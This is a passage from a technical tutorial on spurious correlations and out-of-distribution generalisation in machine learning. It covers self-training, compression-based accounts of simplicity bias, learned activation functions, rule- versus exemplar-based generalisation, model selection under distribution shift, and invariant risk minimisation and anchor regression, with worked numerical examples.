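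Because $z_2$ never varies in the training data, the data contain no information about its effect, but a model that uses $s$ still responds to it. If $\alpha=2$, this model is right on every input. If $\alpha=-2$, its error is twice that of the model without $s$. Keeping $s$ gives lower error whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4.

In general, the effect of deleting $s$ depends on the directions in which the training data do not vary. Keeping $s$ helps if it relates to the label in those directions much as it does in the training data. Test groups vary in different directions, so deleting $s$ can help one group and harm another. Khani and Liang also proved that deleting $s$ is not guaranteed to help even when $s$ is independent of the label, because the effect also depends on how the core features are distributed.

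Deleting one spurious feature can increase a model's reliance on another. In an example with three core features and two spurious ones, the model gave each spurious feature a weight of 2/3. Deleting one raised the weight on the other to 1.

To keep the accuracy without depending on $s$, Khani and Liang used self-training:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples with $s$ included.
2. Use this model to label a larger set of unlabelled examples.
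3. Train a new model, without access to $s$, on both sets.

In the small example, the unlabelled data show how $s$ depends on $z_2$, so the new model learns a weight of $\alpha$ on $z_2$ directly. Its predictions match those of the model that uses $s$, but they don't change if someone alters $s$.

Khani and Liang tried this on CelebA with 1,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled photographs. The task was to predict whether a celebrity wears lipstick, and the spurious feature was a separate input recording whether they wear earrings. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last row counts a prediction as correct only if it is right for both values of the earrings input.

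| Group | Share of data | With earrings input | Without it | Self-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| All, either earrings value | 100 | 66.7 | 82.5 | 83.2 |

Deleting the earrings input lowered average accuracy by one point but raised accuracy on the smallest group by almost 26 points. Self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept nearly all of the smallest group's gain.

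Self-training worked less well on pairs of handwritten digits, where the task was to name the left digit and the spurious feature was the label of the right one. The two digits matched in 90% of pairs. On pairs that did not match, accuracy was 53.4% with the spurious feature, 64.1% without it and 56.7% after self-training. The self-trained model learned from labels that the shortcut helped to produce, so it reproduced many of the same mistakes.

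## When a preference for simple functions helps

Simplicity bias leads a network to the shortcut when the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature. But some spurious features are harder to learn, and the bias then steers the network away from them. For example, a scanner might leave only a faint pattern of noise in an image while the disease shows up as a plain white patch. Whether the bias helps depends on which rule is simpler, how well each predicts the label and how much training data there is.

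### The cost of a rule in bits

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) combines these three factors in one formula by treating learning as compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a prediction rule $p$, which takes $L(p)$ bits, and then uses it to encode the labels. Encoding a label takes $-\log_2 q$ bits, where $q$ is the probability the rule gives to that label. A label given a probability of 50% therefore takes one bit, and a label given 90% takes about 0.15 bits.

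If the labels are noisy, even a rule that knows the true probabilities has to spend some bits on each label. This part of the cost is the same for every rule, so it does not affect the choice. Let $D(p)$ be the average number of extra bits per label that rule $p$ needs beyond that minimum. For $N$ training examples, the cheapest rule is

$$\hat p_N = \arg\min_p\,\bigl[L(p) + N\,D(p)\bigr].$$

The length of a rule's description is fixed, but the length of the description needed to correct its errors grows with the data. Minimising the total therefore favours simple rules on small datasets and shifts towards accurate ones as the dataset grows.

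Consider three rules: a simple shortcut $s$, a core rule $c$, and a full rule $f$ that also uses complicated clues about the environment. Suppose each is more complex than the one before, but also predicts the training labels better. The core rule is cheaper than the shortcut if $L_c + N D_c < L_s + N D_s$, and cheaper than the full rule if $L_c + N D_c < L_f + N D_f$. Solving both for $N$ gives

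$$N_{\min} = \frac{L_c-L_s}{D_s-D_c} \;<\; N \;<\; \frac{L_f-L_c}{D_c-D_f} = N_{\max}.$$

In an invented example, the shortcut takes 200 bits plus 0.20 bits per training example, the core rule takes 2,000 bits plus 0.05 per example, and the full rule takes 20,000 bits with no additional bits per example. The thresholds are then $1{,}800/0.15 = 12{,}000$ and $18{,}000/0.05 = 360{,}000$ examples. The table shows the total number of bits for each rule.

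| Training examples | Shortcut | Core rule | Full rule | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 2,050 | 20,000 | Shortcut |
| 12,000 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 20,000 | Shortcut and core rule tie |
| 100,000 | 20,200 | 7,000 | 20,000 | Core rule |
| 360,000 | 72,200 | 20,000 | 20,000 | Core and full rules tie |
| 1,000,000 | 200,200 | 52,000 | 20,000 | Full rule |

If the environment clues were easier to learn, the upper threshold would fall. If the full rule needed 2,600 bits or fewer, the core rule would never need fewer bits than every other option.

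A stronger preference for simplicity can help or harm, depending on the size of the dataset. Multiplying every $L$ by the same factor multiplies both thresholds by that factor too. Doubling every $L$ in this example moves the thresholds to 24,000 and 720,000. The preferred rule would then change from the core rule back to the shortcut with 20,000 examples, and from the full rule to the core rule with 500,000.

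For some datasets, the core rule does not give the shortest description of the data at any dataset size. In the original Colored MNIST, colour disagrees with the training label 15% of the time on average and shape 25% of the time, so encoding each label takes 0.61 bits given colour and 0.81 bits given shape. Colour is also easier to learn, so it always gives a shorter description than shape.

In Waterbirds the bird determines the label, so enough data would favour the core rule. A rule based on how often each background goes with a waterbird needs about 1,170 bits to encode the labels of all 4,795 training images. A perfect core rule can save at most those 1,170 bits. By this account, the background is the better choice if learning to recognise the birds takes at least 1,170 bits more than learning to recognise the backgrounds.

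### A test on coloured digits

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues made a variant of Colored MNIST, where the task is again to separate low digits from high ones. The images come from two environments with opposite links between colour and label. Some versions of the dataset also have a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels down the right edge. Each environment has its own bank of $K$ watermarks. A network that memorises all $2K$ patterns can identify the environment and then determine the label exactly from the colour.

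For the lower threshold, the researchers used no watermarks and took three-quarters of the images from one environment. Colour alone then predicted 75% of the labels, while shape predicted all of them. For the upper threshold, they used 50 watermarks in each environment. They made the environments equally common, so that colour alone was useless, and flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy.

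They estimated $L(p)$ from how quickly a network learns a feature. They shuffled all the other features to make them uninformative, trained the network on more and more examples, and recorded its loss on the examples that came next. If $p_i$ is the network trained on the examples before the $i$-th, and $p_N$ is the final one, then

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\log_2 p_N(y_i\mid x_i)-\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i)\bigr].$$

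This is the total extra loss before the network has finished learning, so a rule counts as simple if the network needs few examples to learn it. (In practice, they retrained the network only at certain dataset sizes.)

They then trained networks on data with all the features present and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each feature in the test images. In the first version, the networks switched from colour to shape as the training set grew. In the second, the networks relied on shape most at intermediate sizes and then switched to the watermarks. Across all the settings, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. Adding noise to the colours made the networks switch to shape earlier. Adding noise to the digit labels made them switch to watermarks earlier, while larger watermark banks delayed that switch.

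Limiting the training data to less than the upper threshold can therefore make a model more robust, but only if the spurious rule is the more complex one. Finding the threshold also requires knowing which features are spurious.

The agreement is impressive, but the theory's complexity estimates come from the same kind of network whose behaviour it predicts. The experiment shows that learning curves for separate features can predict which feature will dominate when they compete, but it does not give a measure of simplicity that applies to every network. Pretraining, for instance, could make a core rule simpler for a network before fine-tuning begins.

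Marty and colleagues also point out that their candidate rules share no features, so the theory predicts sudden switches between rules. The networks instead changed gradually and mixed features near the switching points. Real tasks often have many partly predictive features that interact. The tests used only small, fully connected networks and 32-by-32-pixel images, because estimating a rule's complexity requires training many networks from scratch.

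### Learning a different bias

Researchers can also change a network's simplicity bias directly. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by changing the activation function, which turns each hidden unit's input into its output. The usual choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Earlier work had found ReLU to be an important source of simplicity bias.

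The researchers represented the activation function as a line through about 50 adjustable points, so it could be smooth, jagged or periodic. They learned it in two nested loops:

1. Start a network from random weights and train it with the current activation function on part of the training data.
2. Measure its loss on another part and adjust the activation function to lower that loss.
3. Repeat with new random weights and a new split of the data.

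Starting with new weights each time encourages an activation function that works for new networks rather than one that suits a particular set of weights. To measure a trained network's complexity, the researchers tracked its output along straight lines between training inputs and added up all the rises and falls.

| Task | Effect of learned activation functions, compared with ReLU |
|---|---|
| Classifying images from four standard datasets | Little or no gain |
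| Predicting the class number of the same images as a quantity | Clear gain |
| Classifying rows of 16 tabular datasets | Closed the gap with decision trees |
| Classifying collages of a digit and a photograph | Moved reliance towards the chosen part |
| Modular arithmetic | Faster learning, higher accuracy or both |

For image classification, a search that began from ReLU ended with a function very similar to GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU already in wide use. A search that began from zero found wave-like functions that worked about equally well. The simplicity bias of standard networks seems to suit these datasets. Teney and colleagues suggest this is because researchers developed the networks largely by trial and error on image tasks.

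When the same networks had to predict the class number as a quantity, more complex functions were more accurate. Tabular data also often requires functions that change sharply, since a small change in an input such as the day of the week can completely change the answer. The best level of complexity varied between the tabular datasets, and ReLU was already close to it for some of them. On modular addition, networks with a learned activation function converged about ten times as fast.

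Only the collage experiment tested a shortcut. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either part alone predicted the training label. The ReLU network used only the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. With an activation function learned for the photographs, the network used them much more, but it still did worse than a network trained on collages where only the photograph predicted the label. With enough training, the network with the learned activation function came to rely mainly on the digit again.

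To learn that activation function, the researchers used validation collages in which only the photograph predicted the label. They could not have determined from the ambiguous training data which part to favour, and a second activation function, learned in the same way for the digits, favoured the digits. Most of the other gains in the table are on ordinary test data, so they do not show that less simplicity bias makes models robust to distribution shift. Complexity is also only one aspect of inductive bias. On one image dataset, networks with different activation functions reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity.

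### Rules and exemplars

Two networks can learn the same features equally easily and still generalise differently. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) separates ease of learning from the way a system generalises, using an experiment borrowed from cognitive psychology. Green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The learner sees no green circles during training and then has to name one.

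| Condition | Training objects | What the answer for a green circle reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Whether the learner favours colour or shape |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Whether it can apply the colour rule to a new shape |
| Partial exposure | As in zero shot, plus purple circle (fep) | Whether seeing circles labelled "fep" disrupts that rule |

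A rule-based learner uses as few features as it needs. In the partial-exposure condition, colour still explains every label, so the learner calls the green circle a dax. An exemplar-based learner compares the new object with the training objects on all their features. The green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep, so this learner favours neither label. The researchers measure exemplar bias as accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy with partial exposure.

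In a simple two-dimensional task, a linear classifier had no exemplar bias. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to the training examples, had a strong one, and neural networks fell in between. In a more realistic test, the researchers classified film reviews as positive or negative, with the presence of the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. In the zero-shot condition, where a small recurrent network had never seen the word, it scored 84% on the held-out combination. Its accuracy fell to 30.1% after it had seen "film" in reviews of only one class.

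Adding correctly labelled data can therefore make generalisation worse. On CelebA, Dasgupta and colleagues trained a small ResNet to recognise blond hair and tested it on blond men, who were absent from the training data. It scored 49.8% when the training data included dark-haired men and 68.2% without them. With no men in the training data, the network could not learn to associate men with dark hair.

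The size of the correlation does not fully explain this effect. In tests on six pairs of CelebA attributes that split the photographs roughly evenly, another training mixture with the same correlation as partial exposure gave results close to the zero-shot ones. However, that mixture contained some examples of the tested combination, which probably made the test easier. A single correlation coefficient leaves out which combinations the model has seen.

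Rule-based generalisation is the right choice if the rule applies to new combinations, as in Waterbirds. It can go wrong when a category has many exceptions. In English, for example, adding "-ed" works for most new verbs but gives "goed" for "go", so a learner has to store "went" separately. Dasgupta and colleagues likewise note that a rule can overgeneralise in domains with many rare cases. A preference for few features helps only if those features determine the label in the cases that matter.

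### When an added bias helps

The compression formula gives a general condition for when an added bias helps. Suppose a new architecture or penalty adds $b_s$ bits to the cost of the shortcut and $b_c$ bits to the cost of the core rule. The core rule is then cheaper if

$$b_s-b_c \;>\; (L_c-L_s)-N(D_s-D_c).$$

For the invented case with 5,000 examples, the right-hand side is $1{,}800-750 = 1{,}050$, so the bias has to increase the penalty on the shortcut by at least 1,050 more than the penalty on the core rule. Penalising both equally has no effect on the choice between them. An added bias therefore helps under shift when it penalises shortcuts more than the core rule, by enough to change which rule training finds.

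In the stars and moons experiment, convolutions meet this condition because they block the location rule but not the shape rule. A ridge penalty can fail to meet it, because under ERM the penalty moves weight from the core feature to a correlated shortcut.

The condition also explains why no bias can help under every shift. In the simplified Waterbirds data without exceptions, the two unseen combinations can be labelled in four ways. Whatever a learning method predicts for them, both predictions are right under one labelling, only one is right under two others, and neither is right under the last. If all four labellings are equally likely, every method averages 50% accuracy on them.

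This is a small case of the "no free lunch" theorem. One objection to applying it to real problems is that real tasks are not a random sample of all possible tasks. Teney and colleagues accept that a preference for simplicity works very well on average and argue only that it is not the best choice for every task.

However, the limit still applies when some tasks are more likely than others. The same photographs could sensibly be used to identify birds or habitats. If the training labels fit both tasks, a fixed bias must favour one, and it will be wrong when someone wants the other. The best bias also depends on the size of the shift. In the earlier linear example with a noisy core measurement, dropping the shortcut lowered error only if the correlation weakened enough. Choosing a bias therefore requires some knowledge of what will change and what will stay the same.

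### Accuracy in and out of distribution

Nobody would need this knowledge to choose between models if the most accurate ones on ordinary test data were also the most accurate on shifted data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reviews the many studies that have found such a relationship. In one large comparison, Miller and colleagues found that the two accuracies nearly always increased together along a straight line when plotted on a suitable scale. Wenzel and colleagues later found more varied patterns but reported no cases where higher accuracy on ordinary data came with lower accuracy on shifted data.

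| Pattern across models | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Both accuracies rise together | The shift is mild |
| Similar ordinary accuracy, very different shifted accuracy | Several features fit the training data, but not all remain reliable |
| Low shifted accuracy for every model | The shift is too severe for the training to transfer |
| No clear trend | Several solutions fit, and models also differ in how well they learn the task |
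| One accuracy rises as the other falls | The training objective rewards features that mislead under the shift |

Colored MNIST shows how the last pattern can arise. If a model classifies a fraction $r$ of images by colour and the rest by shape, its accuracy is $75+10r$ percent on data like the training set and $75-65r$ percent on the reversed test set. As $r$ increases, each percentage point gained on data like the training set accompanies a loss of 6.5 points on the reversed test set.

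Teney and colleagues tested whether this happens on real data using Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images in which the task is to detect tumours at a new hospital. They retrained only the final layer of ten pretrained networks, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. For most of the networks, longer training increased accuracy at the original hospitals but reduced it at the new one. The trend was often faint because accuracy at the original hospitals varied little, but it became much clearer when they added classifiers trained to depend on different features from one another.

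They found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. A trade-off is not inevitable on Waterbirds, because a perfect bird classifier would do best by both measures. The inverse pattern occurs among the imperfect models that training produces.

Earlier studies may have missed inverse patterns because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten pretrained networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, the inverse trend disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. Nobody knows how common inverse patterns are in practice, since these experiments cover only a few datasets.

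The choice of test data can hide trade-offs too. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks do not contain the kind of shift that makes a spurious feature harmful. They derived conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and showed that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined failed this test, which would explain why ERM often does best on them. The result also fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that diversity shift dominates many benchmarks, since a diversity shift such as a new drawing style need not reverse any correlation.

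Even when a test set contains harmful changes, averaging can hide them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and searched the shifted test data for examples on which the models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Their method, OODSelect, gives each test example a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to minimise the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples, for a chosen number of examples. The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

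| Dataset | Shifted test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| TerraIncognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the whole test set and −0.60 for the subset. Most of the examples can show the opposite trend from the whole test set if accuracy changes more on the rest. For example, if a model loses one point on 77% of the patients but gains ten points on the other 23%, its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points. On PACS, the subset in the table is small, but the correlation was already close to zero for a selected 60% of the images, compared with 0.81 for the whole test set.

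A search designed to find negative correlations could produce them by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples using some models and calculated the correlations using others. The negative correlation on the X-rays was weaker but still present when the two sets of models came from different architecture families. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the most frequently misclassified examples, so the selected subsets are not simply the hardest examples. Choosing the images least like the training data did not produce the negative correlations either, which suggests that unfamiliarity alone does not explain them.

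The spurious features responsible are harder to identify. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had a label for certain conditions of the lung lining, compared with 61% of the full test set, but this difference does not show that the models used a shortcut related to those conditions. Attempts to automatically describe the other subsets gave inconsistent results.

The researchers also tested vision-language models, which can classify images without training on the dataset. Their accuracies on the ordinary data and the selected examples rose together, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. This is not good evidence of robustness, because both sets of images may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

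### Choosing a model

Ordinary validation estimates how well a rule predicts data like the training data. In the compression formula, this means comparing rules by $D(p)$. Validation can reject a simple shortcut if one of the candidate models has learned the core rule and the core rule predicts better, but not a spurious rule that predicts better than the core rule. In the invented example, validation would favour the core rule over the shortcut and the full rule over both.

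*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared ERM with invariant risk minimisation, which seeks predictors that work in every environment. The comparison covered three text datasets and three ways of creating a spurious correlation. ERM had higher ordinary accuracy in all nine combinations, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. When the shortcut reversed, invariant risk minimisation was more accurate in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, so choosing by ordinary validation would have selected the method that did worse after the reversal every time.

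*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that fine-tuning two vision-language models on a higher proportion of examples with misleading correlations improved their accuracy on new types of misleading correlation but reduced it on ordinary examples. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how often each kind of example will occur in use.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a training method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings and stopping point. The paper's DomainBed benchmark allows three ways to make that choice, using validation data from the training sources, each training source held out in turn, or data from the test source. With careful tuning, ERM matched or beat the specialised methods tested.

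Holding out a training source helps if the spurious correlation changes enough between sources. Holding one out does not help in Colored MNIST, because colour predicts the label better than shape in both training sources. Validation on the test source reveals the problem, but it requires labelled examples from the new distribution.

Several methods try to estimate accuracy without those labels, using the model's confidence on the new inputs or how often different models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that most of them ranked models well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts. They also failed on test groups with strong spurious correlations, where a model that relies on a shortcut can be wrong with high confidence and other models that learned the same shortcut will agree with it. The estimates ranked the models reasonably well when the researchers instead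 grouped PACS images by category, which involves no strong spurious correlation. The average rank correlations were then between 0.64 and 0.79.

Group labels in the validation data can supply the missing information even if the training data have none. In the margin experiments by Puli and colleagues, ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was about 15 points higher when they used such labels to choose the settings.

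## Learning what stays constant across environments

Choosing an inductive bias requires knowledge of what will change, and data from several environments can supply some of it. If a feature predicts the label in the same way at five hospitals, it will probably do so at a sixth. A feature whose relation to the label already differs between the five is less likely to predict it reliably at a sixth. Several training methods therefore look for predictors that are equally valid in every training environment.

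### Invariant causal prediction

The idea comes from the study of causes. The direct causes of a quantity usually keep their relation to it when other things change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this into a statistical test. They assume that the label in environment $e$ follows

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e,$$

where only the features in some set $S^*$ have nonzero weights. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of those features and has the same distribution in every environment, while the inputs can change in any way. In a linear causal model, the direct causes of $Y$ form such a set, provided that no environment interferes with $Y$ itself. The faster of the two versions of the method works as follows:

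1. For each subset of the features, fit a linear regression to the pooled data.
2. Test whether the regression's errors have the same mean and variance in every environment, and reject the subset if they do not.
3. Report the features that belong to every subset that passed.

With a test at the 5% level, the chance of rejecting $S^*$ is at most 5%. If $S^*$ passes, step 3 cannot report any feature outside it. The method therefore has at least a 95% chance of avoiding false discoveries, however few environments there are. However, it may report no features. With a single environment, even the empty set is a valid explanation, so there is no evidence for any feature.

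Peters and colleagues applied the method to experiments in which biologists had switched off individual genes. The activity of one gene varied more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells, which ruled out the empty set of predictors. Once the regression included a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene remained a plausible cause.

Testing every subset is impractical for large inputs, since 20 features already have about a million subsets. In images, the individual pixels are not meaningful causes anyway. The test can also reject the right answer, as in an example from Arjovsky and colleagues:

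$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1).$$

Here $X_1$ causes the label, which causes $X_2$. The two training environments have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. The table shows the best regression weights for each.

| Features used | Weights, σ² = 10 | Weights, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

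Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same weight in both environments. But its errors have a variance of 10 in one and 20 in the other, so invariant causal prediction would reject it given enough data.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, requires only that the best predictor be the same, and it can learn its own features. It splits a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ that uses them. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

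$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

In words, the model should have low loss, and a classifier fitted to the same features in any single environment should not have lower loss there than $w$.

Checking this constraint exactly would require solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, treats the whole network as $\Phi$ and fixes $w$ at the number 1:

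$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

The derivative is zero if scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would not reduce the loss in that environment. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty matters compared with ordinary accuracy.

The example above shows how the penalty can single out the cause. For the predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ and squared error, the derivative is zero when

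$$\sigma^2\,(a+2b-a^2-2b^2-2ab)=b^2.$$

With one environment, the equation has infinitely many solutions. If it must hold for both $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, the left side doubles while the right side stays the same, so both sides must be zero. This gives $b=0$ and either $a=0$ or $a=1$. The solution $a=0$ always predicts zero and has a higher loss, so the remaining solution is $a=1$, which uses $X_1$ alone.

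The invariant predictor has an average squared error of 15 in training. ERM on the pooled data gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.94 and has an error of 0.94. If $X_2$ became $-Y$ plus noise in a new environment with $\sigma^2=15$, the ERM predictor's error would rise to about 110, while the invariant predictor's would still be 15.

In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label more reliably in one training environment than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. Arjovsky and colleagues found that IRM reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% on a test set where the relationship between colour and label was reversed. On the same test set, ERM reached 17.1% and a network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%.

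### The penalty weight and other penalties

The penalty weight has to be large for this to work. Suppose a network could use only colour or only shape. Colour gives an average cross-entropy of about 0.42 and shape gives 0.56, but the squared derivative for the colour rule is only about 0.007 in each environment. The weight must therefore exceed roughly 20 before shape has the lower total loss. Researchers have used much larger values. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the original result used a penalty weight of about 91,000 after a warm-up of 190 steps, settings found by a random search over 50 trials.

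The timing of the weight increase also matters. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) found that the original algorithm worked on Colored MNIST only if the weight jumped to its high value after roughly 200 to 300 steps. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activity inside a network, made IRM more reliable and removed the need for the jump. On an extended version of the dataset, the original algorithm did not work well with any timing.

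Other methods penalise different signs of instability. One variant penalises the variance of the loss between environments, and *Fishr* compares the variance of the gradients. These penalties make different assumptions. In the regression example, the correct predictor has errors of 10 and 20 in the two environments, while the ERM predictor has errors of 0.92 and 0.96. Penalising differences in loss would favour the shortcut because the label noise differs between the environments.

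### Anchor regression

IRM aims for a predictor that works however much the spurious features change. Protection against such extreme shifts can cost a lot of accuracy when the actual shift is small. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, made the amount of protection adjustable for linear models. An anchor $A$ is a variable from outside the system that makes the data vary, such as a label for the environment. Their estimator is

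$$b^\gamma=\arg\min_b\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[((I-P_A)(Y-X^\top b))^2\bigr]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P_A(Y-X^\top b))^2\bigr].$$

If $A$ labels the environments, $P_A$ replaces each prediction error with the average error in its environment. The first term measures how errors vary within environments, and the second measures how they differ between environments. Setting $\gamma=1$ weights both terms equally and gives ordinary least squares. With $\gamma=0$, the method ignores differences between environments. As $\gamma \to \infty$, it approaches two-stage least squares, a method from economics that uses only the variation in $X$ that comes from $A$.

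Their example has a hidden variable $H$ that affects both the input and the label:

$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y.$$

The anchor is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $H$ and the two noise terms have variance 1. The true effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1. A larger weight uses $X$ as a stand-in for $H$, which fails if $X$ moves for some other reason. The formula gives

$$b^\gamma=\frac{4+\gamma}{2+\gamma},\qquad \text{Error}(t)=1+(3-b)^2+(1-b)^2(1+t^2),$$

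where $t$ is the size of a shift in $X$ that replaces $A$ in a new environment. The table shows the resulting squared errors.

| Setting | Weight on $X$ | Training error | Error, shift of 1.8 | Error, shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.24 | 12.00 |
| γ = 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 7.22 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 4.76 |
| γ → ∞ | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

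Compared with least squares, $\gamma=5$ raises the training error by 12% and full protection raises it by 36%. Full protection gives the lowest error of the four only for shifts larger than about 3.5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that $b^\gamma$ minimises the worst error over all shifts up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as strong as those in training, which for $\gamma=5$ means shifts of up to 2.24 here. Ordinary validation is unsuitable for choosing $\gamma$ for this purpose, because it would lead to $\gamma=1$.

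The guarantee covers only shifts in directions in which the anchor already moves the training data. In Colored MNIST, the environments differ in how colour relates to the label, while the average colour and the average label are about the same in both. The second term would then be close to zero for any linear predictor, so anchor regression would offer almost no protection.

Knowing the true causal effect is not always enough either. In a second example, the new environment shifted the hidden variable instead of $X$, and a predictor that used the true causal effect did worse than least squares at every shift strength tested.

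### When more data does not help ERM

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared how much data ERM and IRM need. Their answer depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, where the whole input keeps its relation to the label, both methods approach the same correct predictor. For a choice among $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidate models, a failure probability of $\delta$ and a tolerated excess loss of $\nu$, ERM needs at most

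$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples, where $L$ bounds the loss. For a large set of candidates, the bound for IRM differs only in having 4 in place of 2 inside the logarithm. With a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 4% more data.

The methods differ if a hidden confounder affects both the label and a spurious feature, or if the label causes the spurious feature, as it causes $X_2$ in the earlier example. ERM then remains biased with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models, IRM comes within a distance of $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the correct weights if the number of examples exceeds

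$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

Here $L'$ bounds the gradient in the penalty, and $\epsilon$ is the largest penalty the method allows. A larger penalty weight corresponds to a smaller $\epsilon$. Halving the distance requires dividing $\epsilon$ by four, and therefore 16 times as many examples. With little data, a very large weight may mostly penalise chance differences between environments.

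The result also requires varied environments, and the number needed grows like $n^p$ for $n$ input coordinates and a polynomial of degree $p$. Ten coordinates and a quadratic relation therefore need on the order of 100 environments.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the theory on four versions of Colored MNIST, with between 1,000 and 60,000 training examples. IRM did better than ERM in the three versions where colour was a consequence of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both. ERM still did poorly in all three when given more data. But when colour and label shared a hidden cause, IRM was only slightly better than guessing, misclassifying about 45% of the test images, compared with 70% for ERM.

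In the fourth version, shape determined the label exactly, and the researchers created the correlation by keeping more images in which colour and label agreed. Neither method was clearly better. Waterbirds resembles this version, so in theory IRM would gain no advantage from splitting it into environments with different mixes of birds and backgrounds, because the ideal bird classifier already minimises the ordinary loss.

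This work on data requirements continues in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) and *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026).

### Too few environments

Real datasets often have only a few environments. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that linear IRM generalises if there are at least $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different environments, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates and $r$ is the number of independent features in the representation. With 100 coordinates and 10 features, that is 100 environments. They called the result pessimistic because two or three environments were enough in their experiments.

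Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper threshold for a classification task in which every feature is normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label. The means of the core features are the same in every environment, while those of the $d_e$ spurious features vary. When the input is a linear mixture of the features and training data are unlimited, the best solution to the IRM objective is the ideal predictor only if there are more than $d_e$ environments.

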